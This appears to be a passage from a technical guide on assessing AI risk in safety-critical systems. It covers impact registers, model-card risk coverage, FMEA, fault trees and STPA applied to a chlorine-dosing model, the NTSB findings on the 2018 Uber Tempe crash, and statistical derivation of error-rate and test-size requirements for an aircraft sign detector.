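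*SoK*, the survey of AI and security in critical infrastructure, divides risk differently, into five categories: the emergence of new AI capabilities, their routes into a system, the spread of failures between systems, the erosion of control, and the strain on institutions that have to respond. These categories follow a risk from beginning to end, which helps a security team find where to intervene, but none of them is a type of loss.

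### Sorting causes, properties and harms

The lists are easier to compare after the analyst has classified each entry as a cause, a property or a harm. A cause is an event or condition that can lead to harm, such as a false alarm. A property is a quality, such as accuracy, that the system has to some degree even when nothing is happening. A harm is a loss that somebody or something suffers. The simplest test for a harm is to imagine that the entry occurred and nothing followed from it. If nobody would be worse off and the environment would be unchanged, the entry is not a harm.

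Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024), in the US Department of Transportation white paper *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, similarly define harm as realised damage or injury to people or property. They describe an AI function that fails to detect a pedestrian, which can lead to a crash. Their examples of harm also include staying on an incorrect path and driving in the wrong lane. A car can do either on an empty road without damaging anything, so under their definition these are conditions that can lead to harm, not harms themselves. The definition is also too narrow for an impact list because it omits injuries to rights and damage to the environment.

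| Proposed category | Source | Kind | Example of a resulting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model drift | CISA | Cause | Illness from underdosed water |
| Alarm errors | CISA | Cause | Lost production after a needless shutdown |
| Dependency on AI | CISA | Cause | Injury when nobody can run the plant by hand |
| Lack of explainability | CISA, Camacho and colleagues | Property | Longer outage while engineers look for the fault |
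| Accuracy | Camacho and colleagues | Property | Injury to an undetected pedestrian |
| Spread between systems | *SoK* | Cause | Loss of supply in a second town |
| Exposure to cyberattack | Khan and Prithula | Cause | Theft of customers' money |
| Bodily injury | Khan and Prithula | Harm | (already a harm) |
| Job loss | Khan and Prithula | Harm | (already a harm) |

The sorting also determines where each entry belongs. Properties become requirements that testers can check, causes become parts of scenarios, and only harms go into the register of impacts. All three are equally important. Drift, for example, is not itself a harm, but a plant that ignores it may soon suffer harm as a result.

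The same entry can be a cause of harm for one party and a harm for another. Operators' loss of manual skills is a new cause of accidents at the plant, but it also harms any operator whose trade has lost its value in the labour market. In other cases, the wrong output and the harm happen together. If a delivery service's routing model excludes a neighbourhood because of who lives there, the residents lose equal access to the service as soon as the decision takes effect. The analyst should record this as an injury to personal rights, without a second entry for the biased decision. Explainability is usually a property, but where a contract or law entitles a customer to an explanation, failing to provide one is an injury to the customer's rights.

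With these exceptions, the sorting supports Camacho and colleagues. The agencies' table adds almost nothing but causes and properties, and the harms in its second column fit the tree. HARM66+ contains some harms that are harder to place, such as "collapse of epistemic trust", in which people no longer share ways to establish what is true. This harm would seldom matter for a system that doses chlorine, though it could matter greatly for one that writes news.

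Advocates of separate lists have a stronger case against older security checklists than against the tree. Camacho and colleagues themselves observe that cybersecurity frameworks from previous decades gave little or no attention to people's rights and physical risks. Many of the impacts in the AI documents will be new to a team still using such a checklist.

Khan and Prithula describe "meta-harms", factors that shape how harm develops but are not harms themselves. One is the potential for small harms to become severe when a system repeats them across a population. For example, a navigation model that sends 10,000 drivers on a two-minute detour wastes more than 300 hours in total. Lost time is a familiar impact, and the AI component changes only its amount.

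### Counting the same loss twice

Impact lists often include erroneous decisions and loss of control alongside injuries and damage. These events can cause harm, but they don't always. A robot's vision model can mistake a shadow for a kerb without consequences, and a robot can roll out of control down an empty street without injuring anyone or damaging anything. If the analyst gives such events a value because of the injuries they may cause, and then lists the injuries as well, the total includes the same loss more than once.

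In a hypothetical example, a company runs 40 delivery robots on the pavements of a hilly town. It expects two injuries a year and, for planning purposes, values each at €20,000. Both start with a wrong decision by the vision model, and in one of them the robot also runs downhill after the remote operator loses control of it. The company's draft register assigns each category the full cost of every injury connected with it.

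| Entry in the draft register | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| Erroneous decisions | €40,000 |
| Loss of control | €20,000 |
| Injuries | €40,000 |
| Total | €100,000 |

The real expected loss is €40,000, and the difference from the draft total could affect a purchase. Suppose a better braking system would prevent both injuries and cost €50,000 a year. It looks like good value compared with the draft total, but it costs more than the loss it prevents at the company's own valuation of €20,000 per injury. The company might still buy it, for instance because it considers that valuation too low, but it should make that decision openly.

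The agencies' table poses the same danger if an analyst treats it as an impact register. Eight of its ten risks have some form of reduced safety among their impacts. Suppose a worker is hurt when a model has drifted, nobody can explain its output, and a false alarm has just distracted the operator. An analyst who estimated the safety loss for each row separately and added the results could count that injury three times. It is safer to enter the injury once and label it with the contributing causes.

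Loss of control stays off the list of impacts. A runaway robot would alarm the town even if it hit no one, but the consequences of that alarm have their own categories. A frightened resident may suffer mental harm, and the company loses deliveries if the council suspends the service. The company should also count runaways that end harmlessly, because they help to estimate how often a harmful one will occur, but that count is a frequency and belongs with the causes.

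### What developers' lists miss

An analyst who buys an AI component may hope to get the list of impacts from its developer. Many developers publish a model card, a short document describing the model, its intended uses and its limitations. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined how well these cards describe risk. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias and misuse.

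Only 64,116 cards, or 14%, had such a section, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information. Most still had the template's request to fill in the risks. Copying was also common, and removing exact duplicates left 2,672 cards with unique risk sections. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to extract the risks, checked its output against human annotations, and merged similar entries to produce a catalogue of 2,863 risks.

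They then compared developers' concerns with the MIT Risk Repository, which collects 967 risks from 43 frameworks, mostly by researchers, and with the AI Incident Database, which had 869 incidents drawn from media reports. The largest gap was in malicious use, such as fraud and manipulation, which made up 22% of incidents and 17% of the repository's risks but only 4% of developers' concerns. Privacy and security accounted for 8% of incidents and 3% of developers' concerns. Developers' concerns were more often about discrimination and toxic content (44%, compared with 27% of incidents) and failures and limitations of the system itself (37%, compared with 24%).

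Overreliance on AI and loss of human agency made up 0.6% of the risks developers listed, 2% of incidents and 7% of the risks researchers listed. The agencies' table for industrial plants has a separate row for this dependency, but a plant that relied on model cards would probably get little warning of it. Developers can hardly supply that warning alone, because the dependency develops in the control room rather than in the model.

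These percentages measure the share of attention each risk receives. The comparison counts all 37,401 mentions of risk, including copies, so a few widely copied cards can influence the developers' figures. The incident figures depend on what journalists report, and Rao and colleagues point out that slow, systemic harms are less likely to make the news. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, and only 9% of the catalogued risks involve inputs other than text, so the catalogue is weak evidence about components that take input from cameras or flow meters.

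The comparison also shows a problem with mixing causes and harms in one list. In one recorded incident, a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. The classification, which has no category for bodily injury, places this incident under system safety, failures and limitations, along with programming bugs and poor output quality. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are not mutually exclusive. An analyst could use them to look for causes but not to count injured people.

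Model cards are more useful for tracing causes. Some developers describe precise limits, such as text longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) or particular image distortions, while others write only that a model "makes mistakes". Rao and colleagues recommend that every risk description at least state the situation in which harm might occur, since a behaviour such as "outputs realistic faces" could lead to many harms or to none.

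### Building the list for a delivery robot

Camacho and colleagues give six criteria, drawn from decision analysis, for a good list of impacts. The list should be comprehensive, measurable, non-overlapping, relevant, unambiguous and understandable. The company with the 40 robots can use these criteria to improve a draft list. Suppose its engineers have proposed ten impacts: perception errors, loss of control, safety, injuries, AI bias, privacy, reputation, robot downtime, failed deliveries and carbon emissions.

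The company removes perception errors and loss of control from the register because they are causes, and safety because it is a property. Robot downtime overlaps with failed deliveries, because an idle robot matters to the company mainly when orders go undelivered. The company keeps failed deliveries, which are easy to count and visible to customers.

"AI bias" is ambiguous. It could mean that the vision model detects wheelchair users less reliably than other pedestrians. In that case the harm is physical injury, and the company should record injuries to wheelchair users separately. It could also mean that robots tend to stop on dropped kerbs and block wheelchair users. In that case the harm is obstructed access, which is a harm to personal rights, and the draft had no category for it.

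Damage to reputation is a real loss but hard to measure directly, so the company instead counts the customers who cancel after an incident. Carbon emissions are irrelevant if the company is only deciding how fast the robots may travel, because the options differ very little in emissions. They would be relevant if the company were choosing between robots and vans.

The draft also omits deaths, damage to other people's property, and pollution from a battery fire. HARM66+ can help find such gaps, since Khan and Prithula intend it partly as a checklist for harms that nobody has considered. Its entry on harm to animals, for example, might remind the company of guide dogs. A robot that injures one causes a veterinary bill and may also leave the owner unable to go out. Khan and Prithula also recommend considering how long a harm lasts and whether it is reversible, so the company grades injuries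 as minor, serious but temporary, or permanent.

| Impact category | Unit | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | People | Remove the person from injuries |
| Physical and mental injuries | People, in three grades | One entry per person per incident, however many causes |
| Obstructed access | Occasions on which someone cannot pass for over a minute | Count separately from any injury |
| Breaches of privacy | People whose images reach someone with no right to see them | Enter fines under other costs |
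| Property damage | Euros | Include other people's property and animals |
| Failed deliveries | Orders | Do not add robot downtime |
| Lost customers | Customers who cancel | Exclude the failed order itself |
| Environmental damage | Square metres of polluted ground | Enter clean-up under other costs |
| Other costs | Euros | Exclude compensation for injuries already counted |

The last rule prevents a less obvious kind of double counting. Compensation is a payment for an injury, so a register that includes both the value of the injury and the payment counts the same loss twice. An accountant who wants to know only what the company will pay would instead enter the compensation and leave out the value of the injury. Either choice is legitimate, but the company has to decide whose losses it is measuring.

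Before estimating anything, two analysts can test the list by independently classifying the same invented incident. Suppose low sun makes the vision model see an obstacle that isn't there, and a robot stops on a crossing for ten minutes. A wheelchair user cannot get past, a cyclist swerves and breaks a wrist, six orders spoil, and two customers cancel. Both analysts should record one obstruction, one serious but temporary injury, six failed deliveries and two lost customers. They should not record the imaginary obstacle. If their records differ, the company should rewrite the definitions that caused the disagreement.

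## Tracing an AI error to physical harm

After the impact register lists the losses, the analyst looks for ways a wrong output could cause them. Engineers mainly use three methods. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from each part's failures to their effects. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to its causes. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses and looks for commands that could cause them. The first two were developed for hardware, and both become less informative when a part has learned its behaviour from data.

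### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA is a table with one row for each way a part can fail. The analyst fills it in as follows.

1. List the parts and the function of each.
2. For each part, list the failure modes, meaning the ways it can fail to perform that function.
3. Trace the effect of each failure mode on neighbouring parts and on the whole system.
4. Note the likely causes, and any check that would catch the failure.
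5. Grade severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiply the grades to rank the rows.
6. Change the design where the product is too high, then grade again.

Suppose the analysts at the waterworks grade a stopped dosing pump 9 for severity, 3 for frequency and 2 for difficulty of detection, because an alarm sounds at once. The product of the grades is 54. If the model's estimate of chlorine demand is too low, the analysts also grade that error 9 for severity, and they give it 5 for detection because the analyser sits 40 minutes downstream. The company has records of pump failures but no failure rate for the model, so the analysts have to guess the frequency grade. A grade of 2 gives a product of 90 and a grade of 7 gives 315, which could change where the error ranks among the other risks.

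The table is still worth making. If the analysts treat the model as a single part, they can list the ways its output might fail: too low, too high, late, frozen at an old value, or missing. They will also find the sensor failures that make its output wrong. But the row "estimate too low" has causes ranging from a flood to a new factory upstream, and the analysts can't break it down further, because the numbers inside a trained model have no separate functions to list. According to Khlaaf, FMEA belongs within a wider framework that covers the behaviour of the whole system.

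FMEA also considers one failure at a time, so it can miss harm that occurs without any failure. Suppose the true chlorine demand is 1.2 milligrams per litre and the model estimates 0.9, which is within its permitted error of 0.3. Adding the planned residual of 0.5 gives a set point of 1.4. If the meter on the chlorine feed reads 10% high, which is within its specification, the pump delivers about 1.27. The residual is then less than 0.1, although neither the model nor the meter has failed.

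### Fault tree analysis

A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to one accident or hazardous state, the top event.

1. Define the top event precisely.
2. Ask what could directly cause it. Join the causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, or with an AND gate if they must all occur.
3. Repeat the question for each cause until the branches end in basic events, whose probabilities the analyst can estimate.
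4. Find the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event.
5. Combine the probabilities.

At the waterworks, the top event is unchlorinated water entering the mains. It requires both an underdose and an open outlet valve, so an AND gate joins the two. Either a stopped pump or a low estimate can cause the underdose, so an OR gate joins those. The pump fails once per 50,000 hours, or about 0.18 times a year. With 12 serious underestimates a year and shutdown coming too late one time in six, the tree gives (12 + 0.18) × 1/6, or about two top events a year. Nearly all of these come from underestimates, so a better pump would make almost no difference.

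That multiplication assumes the two events under the AND gate are independent. Suppose the storms that confuse the model also wash leaves into the analyser's sampling pipe and block it half the time, leaving an old reading on the operator's screen. The operator then misses every underdose in the blocked half and one in six of the rest, or 58% overall, and top events rise from two a year to seven. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several units at once. A fault tree can include it only if someone identifies the shared cause.

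A fault tree also stops early at a learned component. An engineer can trace a stopped pump to its motor, seal or power supply, but an analyst cannot break "model underestimates demand" down into failed parts in the same way. The analyst can instead split the event by river condition, but the tree does not help find conditions that nobody has listed.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

STPA, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as the result of inadequate control, whether or not any part has failed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies the method to a robot that assists with breast imaging, and traces many modern safety problems to unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

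1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard describes the state of the whole system, so "brake failure" is a cause and does not qualify. More than about ten hazards usually means too much detail.
2. Draw the control structure, with commands running down from controllers to the processes they control and feedback running up.
3. For each command, or control action, find the contexts in which it would lead to a hazard.
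4. Explain how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a safe command might go unexecuted. These explanations are the loss scenarios.

In the third step, the analyst checks four possibilities. A controller may fail to give a command that the situation needs, or give one that is harmful in that situation. It may give a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order. It may also stop a continuous command too soon or apply it for too long. For each error, the analyst records the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context matters most because engineers would never include a command that was unsafe in every situation.

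STPA is deliberately a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. They also don't consider how likely the action is, so an analyst who needs a risk figure has to add probabilities afterwards.

### The chlorine model worked through STPA

The following example is invented, and its limits are assumptions, not actual water standards. The losses are illness, interrupted supply and the cost of flushing the mains. The two hazards are unchlorinated water entering the mains (H-1) and water with more than 3 milligrams of chlorine per litre entering the mains (H-2).

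The operator, at the top of the control structure, receives the analyser's readings and can switch the model off and shut the outlet valve. Below the operator, the model reads the river sensors and sends a dose set point to the programmable controller, which runs the pump. The controller gets feedback from the meter on the chlorine feed, but the model gets none from the analyser, so it can be wrong for hours without any signal that would correct it. This gap is visible in the control structure diagram before any errors are analysed.

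The command to examine is the model's set point.

| Kind of error | Unsafe control action | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The model sends no new set point while the river turns muddy, and the pump keeps to the old dose [H-1] | If no set point arrives for 10 minutes, the controller must take the dose from a fixed table of turbidity values |
| Given when harmful | The model sets 1.9 milligrams per litre in muddy water that needs 2.9 [H-1], or 12 in clear water [H-2] | Whatever the model sends, the controller must never exceed 4 milligrams per litre, or go below 3 when turbidity is over 40 units |
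| Wrong time or order | The model raises the dose half an hour after muddy water reaches the pump [H-1] | The dose must reach its new value before the muddy water reaches the pump |
| Wrong duration | The model ends the storm dose while dissolved matter is still using up chlorine [H-1] | The dose may fall only after the analyser's readings show that demand has fallen |

The upper limit of 4 milligrams per litre follows from the second hazard. If the river water's chlorine demand never drops below 1 milligram per litre, a dose of 4 leaves at most 3. The limit has to run on the controller, since one inside the model's software could fail along with the model. It also has to apply to the dose per litre rather than the pump's speed. At the normal flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, a dose of 4 milligrams per litre takes 4 kilograms of chlorine an hour. If the flow halved, the same 4 kilograms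 an hour would produce a dose of 8 milligrams per litre.

A hard limit can also cause harm. In an extreme flood with a demand of 4.2, the water would need a dose of 4.7, and the limit of 4 would leave the town with unchlorinated water. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) repeats the STPA process whenever a new safeguard changes the control structure. In this case, the second pass would add another constraint requiring the outlet valve to close if the required dose exceeds 4.

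The other two constraints concern time. If the model averages turbidity over the past hour to smooth out noise, its dose will lag behind a sudden storm, and a half-hour delay lets through 500 cubic metres of underdosed water. After the storm, the river may look clear while its chlorine demand is still high. The controller can calculate demand by subtracting the analyser's chlorine reading from the dose given 40 minutes earlier. A dose of 3 that leaves 0.8 means a demand of 2.2, so it would be too early to return to the ordinary dose of 1.7.

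The fourth step is to find out why the model might set 1.9 in a storm. The training records may lack storms, or a dirty turbidity meter may show clear water. The model may also set the right dose while an air bubble stops the pump from delivering it. Further up, the engineer who deleted the storm days from the records may never have talked to the operators, who knew how storms affect the river.

STPA assumes that every controller has a process model, an internal picture of what it controls. Engineers can't read that picture in a trained model as they could in a written program. Analysts can therefore use STPA to establish that a low dose in muddy water must not happen, and to suggest why it might, but they need tests to learn whether this model gives such a dose.

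### Adapting STPA to AI

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) examined how well STPA's steps carry over to AI. They studied a linear regression model that warns Dutch clinicians of sepsis in premature infants, a Canadian system that learns by trial and error to set insulin doses without human approval, and text-to-image tools that artists use for storyboards. For the first case, they drew on one meeting and a published paper; for the second, on monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months; and for the third, on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Rismani carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. The team then used the experience to develop a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

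PHASE keeps STPA's four steps and changes the search for unsafe control actions the least. It widens the list of losses to include, for example, privacy and creativity. It draws system boundaries around data collection and model building, because developers control those activities but not what the model learns. At the waterworks, such a boundary would bring the deletion of the storm days into the analysis from the start. PHASE also adds a type of loss scenario in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than its safeguards change.

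Another of PHASE's adaptations concerns who controls whom. If a hospital requires physicians to act on the sepsis alarm, the alarm controls them, even though its official role is to advise. Rismani and colleagues regard this shift as an important source of risk. Leveson and Thomas, however, argue that mistaking a command for feedback seldom affects the results much, because the search for loss scenarios also considers missing or late feedback. The analyst may therefore find the same hazard either way, but PHASE makes it clearer that the hospital's policy needs attention as well as the model.

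The study shows that analysts can apply STPA to quite different kinds of AI, but it is weaker evidence that STPA helps them find more hazards. The people who ran the analyses also judged their benefits, and three cases cannot reveal how many hazards went unnoticed. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' values and assumptions, and suggest that several different analysts work separately and compare lists. They also note that a diagram of commands and feedback represents collaboration and social influence poorly.

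*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adds experiments to find the inputs that a model gets wrong, a problem PHASE does not solve. It studies a simulated delivery drone whose software learned to fly through a forest by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and may fly at up to 15 metres a second. A single network controls the whole flight and cannot be divided into parts, so the researchers divide the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. In each phase they look for actions that are too strong, too weak, badly timed, missing or wrong for the context.

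Senczyszyn and colleagues then systematically vary the conditions: winds up to 40 miles an hour, fog, noisy sensors, a field of view up to half blocked, and sensor readings up to five frames late. At full speed the drone covers its whole 0.25-metre margin in 17 milliseconds. If the sensor took 30 frames a second, a five-frame delay would mean the drone flew 2.5 metres on old information. When the tests uncover failures, the researchers limit where the drone may fly or train it further with changed rewards, then repeat the analysis. They report that the method can reveal loss scenarios that standard evaluations miss, but they offer no formal guarantee, and people still have to interpret the results. The search also covers only the disturbances that the analysts chose to vary.

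Labour is another obstacle. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. It proposes using large language models for the repetitive parts, which may reduce engineers' workload and make the entries more consistent. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* also proposes language-model support, for developers who lack the experts that STPA normally requires. A language model can fill 320 rows quickly, but it might have omitted the leaves in the sampling pipe. A fair trial would need a system whose hazards experts had already established independently.

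The effort can also be worthwhile. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes how two Google engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Google concluded that earlier knowledge of the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This was a company's retrospective judgement about software, so it provides little evidence about physical injuries. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for the loss-scenario step, the least structured of the four. In testing, the procedure was more repeatable and often caught previously unknown flaws, but its extra rules took longer to teach.

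### The Tempe crash, traced backwards

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the following sequence.

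| Seconds before impact | System's label for the woman | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating with unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
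| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator turns the wheel |

The car struck the woman at 39 miles an hour (63 kilometres an hour). The last safeguard was the operator, who had been looking down for about five of the final six seconds while her phone streamed a television programme. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and brake in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The system did not alert the operator when it first detected the emergency, but only 0.2 seconds before impact.

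The braking design is one step further back. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited one second whenever avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then applied the maximum permitted braking only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

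In STPA's terms, the system did not issue a needed braking command, and its one-second wait would have made any such command late. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even without the wait, braking within Uber's limits would still have left an impact at about 30 miles an hour. With the faster build-up of deceleration that Uber adopted after the crash, 20 metres per second cubed, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 miles an hour.

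The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a closed-course test in Britain also found that a standard XC90 avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed greatly before hitting it.

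Before that, the planning software had failed to predict that she would cross. Whenever her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from her movement, and only while it kept labelling her a pedestrian.

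The perception system, the learned part most people would examine first, detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian.

Uber's decisions lay behind all these causes. The company had trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, but the software it put on the road did not properly account for them. In autumn 2017 it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, operator supervision and measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's impairment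 and weak state oversight.

An FMEA of this vehicle might well have included a row for a misclassified pedestrian, but the row could have looked acceptable if the analysts had entered "operator takes over" as the safeguard. STPA would have required them to examine the operator as a controller too, including the feedback she received and how she might act too late.

### What an accuracy score would have hidden

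A detection score would have counted this case as a success, since the system detected the woman in time for the car to stop. A classification score would have recorded the errors but not their effect on planning. Suppose a classifier labels an object ten times a second for five seconds and gets five of the 50 labels wrong, for an accuracy of 90%. Uber's planner would have lost the object's history each time the label changed. At the same accuracy, that would have happened twice if the errors were consecutive, at the start and end of the run, and ten times if they were scattered.

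The classifier's average score over many trips would have revealed even less. Uber's test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash, and most of those trips would have provided little information about a person crossing in the dark with a bicycle. The score would also have left out the one-second wait, the disabled Volvo brakes and the operator's phone, because none of these is part of the classifier.

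After the crash, Uber simulated the same scene with newer software. The system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The newer software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for crossings outside crosswalks, and no longer waited before braking. Because Uber tested these changes together, the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from better classification. Uber would have had to rerun the scene with one change at a time to find out.

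## Estimating the probability of erroneous decisions

The scenarios from the previous task show how a wrong output could lead to harm, and the analyst now has to estimate how often such outputs occur. One calculation derives the highest error rate the model may have from the safety target, and a second uses test data to estimate the model's actual error rate under each operating condition. Pai does the first calculation for an aircraft emergency braking system, and its weaknesses show why analysts also need the second.

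### The braking system and its safety target

No-entry signs at an airport mark areas that taxiing aircraft must not enter, such as a taxiway that carries traffic in the other direction. In Pai's example, a camera on the aircraft films the view ahead, and a neural network checks each image for a sign. Further software collects the network's results for 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detected one in at least six of them, in any order. A controller then sends an alert to the cockpit. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the alert.

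The number of images depends on how much time the system has. It must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot who takes three seconds to react travels 46 metres, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes about 20 more. This leaves roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, so the network has to process about ten images a second.

The pilots' lookout is the main safeguard, and the alert helps if they are distracted. An alert failure is therefore a minor failure condition, which is allowed to occur once in 1,000 flight hours, or about four times in 1,000 flights of four hours each. A fault tree divides this allowance among the causes. Its top event is an alert malfunction, in which the alert either sounds without reason or stays silent when the crew needs it. The causes include hardware failures, faults in the cockpit warning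 system, and a controller malfunction, which can result from an incorrect output from the sign detector.

Pai leaves errors in the conventional software out of the tree, as is usual in aviation, but includes the sign detector's wrong answers. The budget comes from an earlier study of the same system by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), which allots 4 failures in 10,000 flights to missed signs, a tenth of the total. Because an aircraft passes two signs per flight on average, Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, but the halving makes it in effect a limit per sign.

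### From the target to a miss rate per image

The system fails to confirm a sign if the network misses it in at least seven of the 12 images. Suppose that every image has the same probability p of a miss, and that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next no more or less likely. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

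Here pⁱ is the probability that i particular images are misses, (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ is the probability that the others are detections, and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose the i images. There are 792 ways to choose seven images out of 12, so at a miss rate of 0.1 the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 0.000047. Adding the terms for eight to 12 misses gives 0.00005, or one sign in 20,000.

The sum reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124, which is therefore the highest tolerable miss rate. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. The margin matters because the frequency of missed signs rises steeply with p. Increasing the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.124 makes missed signs four times as frequent, and at 0.2 the system would miss 39 signs in 10,000. Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution and allowed a miss rate of 0.19, with five detections needed for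 confirmation. Under the binomial formula, a system with these values would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice Pai's limit.

Pai also derives a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each set of 12 images by adding one standard deviation to the average number of misses and dividing by 12. This requirement is harder to use because testers would have to know whether the ratio applies to every encounter or to an average. Three misses in 12 images already exceed it, although the system still confirms the sign with nine detections. A network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would have three or more misses in about 11% of its encounters.

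### How many test images are enough

Testers can't observe the true miss rate, only the rate in a sample. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true value, whatever the distribution of the data. The number of independent samples must be at least

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true rates, and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger one. Pai chooses 0.001 for δ. For ε, Pai takes the gap between the tolerable rate and the required rate, 0.124 − 0.1 = 0.024, and halves it as a safety margin. The calculation is then ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.60 / 0.000288, which rounds up to 26,393 samples. If the network misses the sign in 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 0.112, at which the binomial formula gives about one missed sign in 10,000.

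Halving ε quadruples the required sample size. Pai calls the figure pessimistic and suggests that methods with stronger assumptions could reduce it. The requirement that samples be independent is a larger difficulty. A team could collect 26,400 images by filming 2,200 signs and keeping 12 images of each, but images taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same thing. The safe course would be to use one image from each of 26,393 encounters.

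At that scale, the image test saves little over testing the whole system directly. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) gives the minimum number of independent trials without a failure needed to show that a failure probability is below a limit α. This number is ln δ / ln(1 − α), where δ is the accepted chance of error. For a limit of 2 in 10,000, this is about 15,000 sign encounters at the usual 5% chance of error, or 34,500 at Pai's stricter 0.1%.

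The result of a test can depend on what is counted as one trial. Patel and Jung studied car detectors that use LiDAR, a laser scanner, on two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They tested whether the share of wrong detections stayed below set limits when conditions changed. Of 240 tests, 168 were conclusive when they treated each frame as independent, but only five were when they counted each continuous recording as one trial. The nuScenes test set has 6,019 frames but only 150 recordings, and it takes at least 368 recordings to show that a limit of 1% is met.

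### False alarms

Pai's numbers cover only encounters with a sign present. The fault tree includes false confirmations, but Pai leaves them out of the calculation and assumes that nothing else at the airport looks like a no-entry sign. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic and plans to add false detections with a model that allows more than two outcomes.

The omission matters because the easiest way to miss fewer signs is to confirm them on weaker evidence. The table below extends Pai's example with an invented error rate. It assumes that the network mistakenly detects a sign in 5% of images that contain none, and that these errors are independent from one image to the next.

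| Detections needed | Highest tolerable miss rate per image | Signs missed per million, at a miss rate of 0.1 | False confirmations per million sets of 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | 0.17 | 3 | 184 |
| 6 of 12 | 0.12 | 50 | 11 |
| 7 of 12 | 0.08 | 541 | 0.5 |

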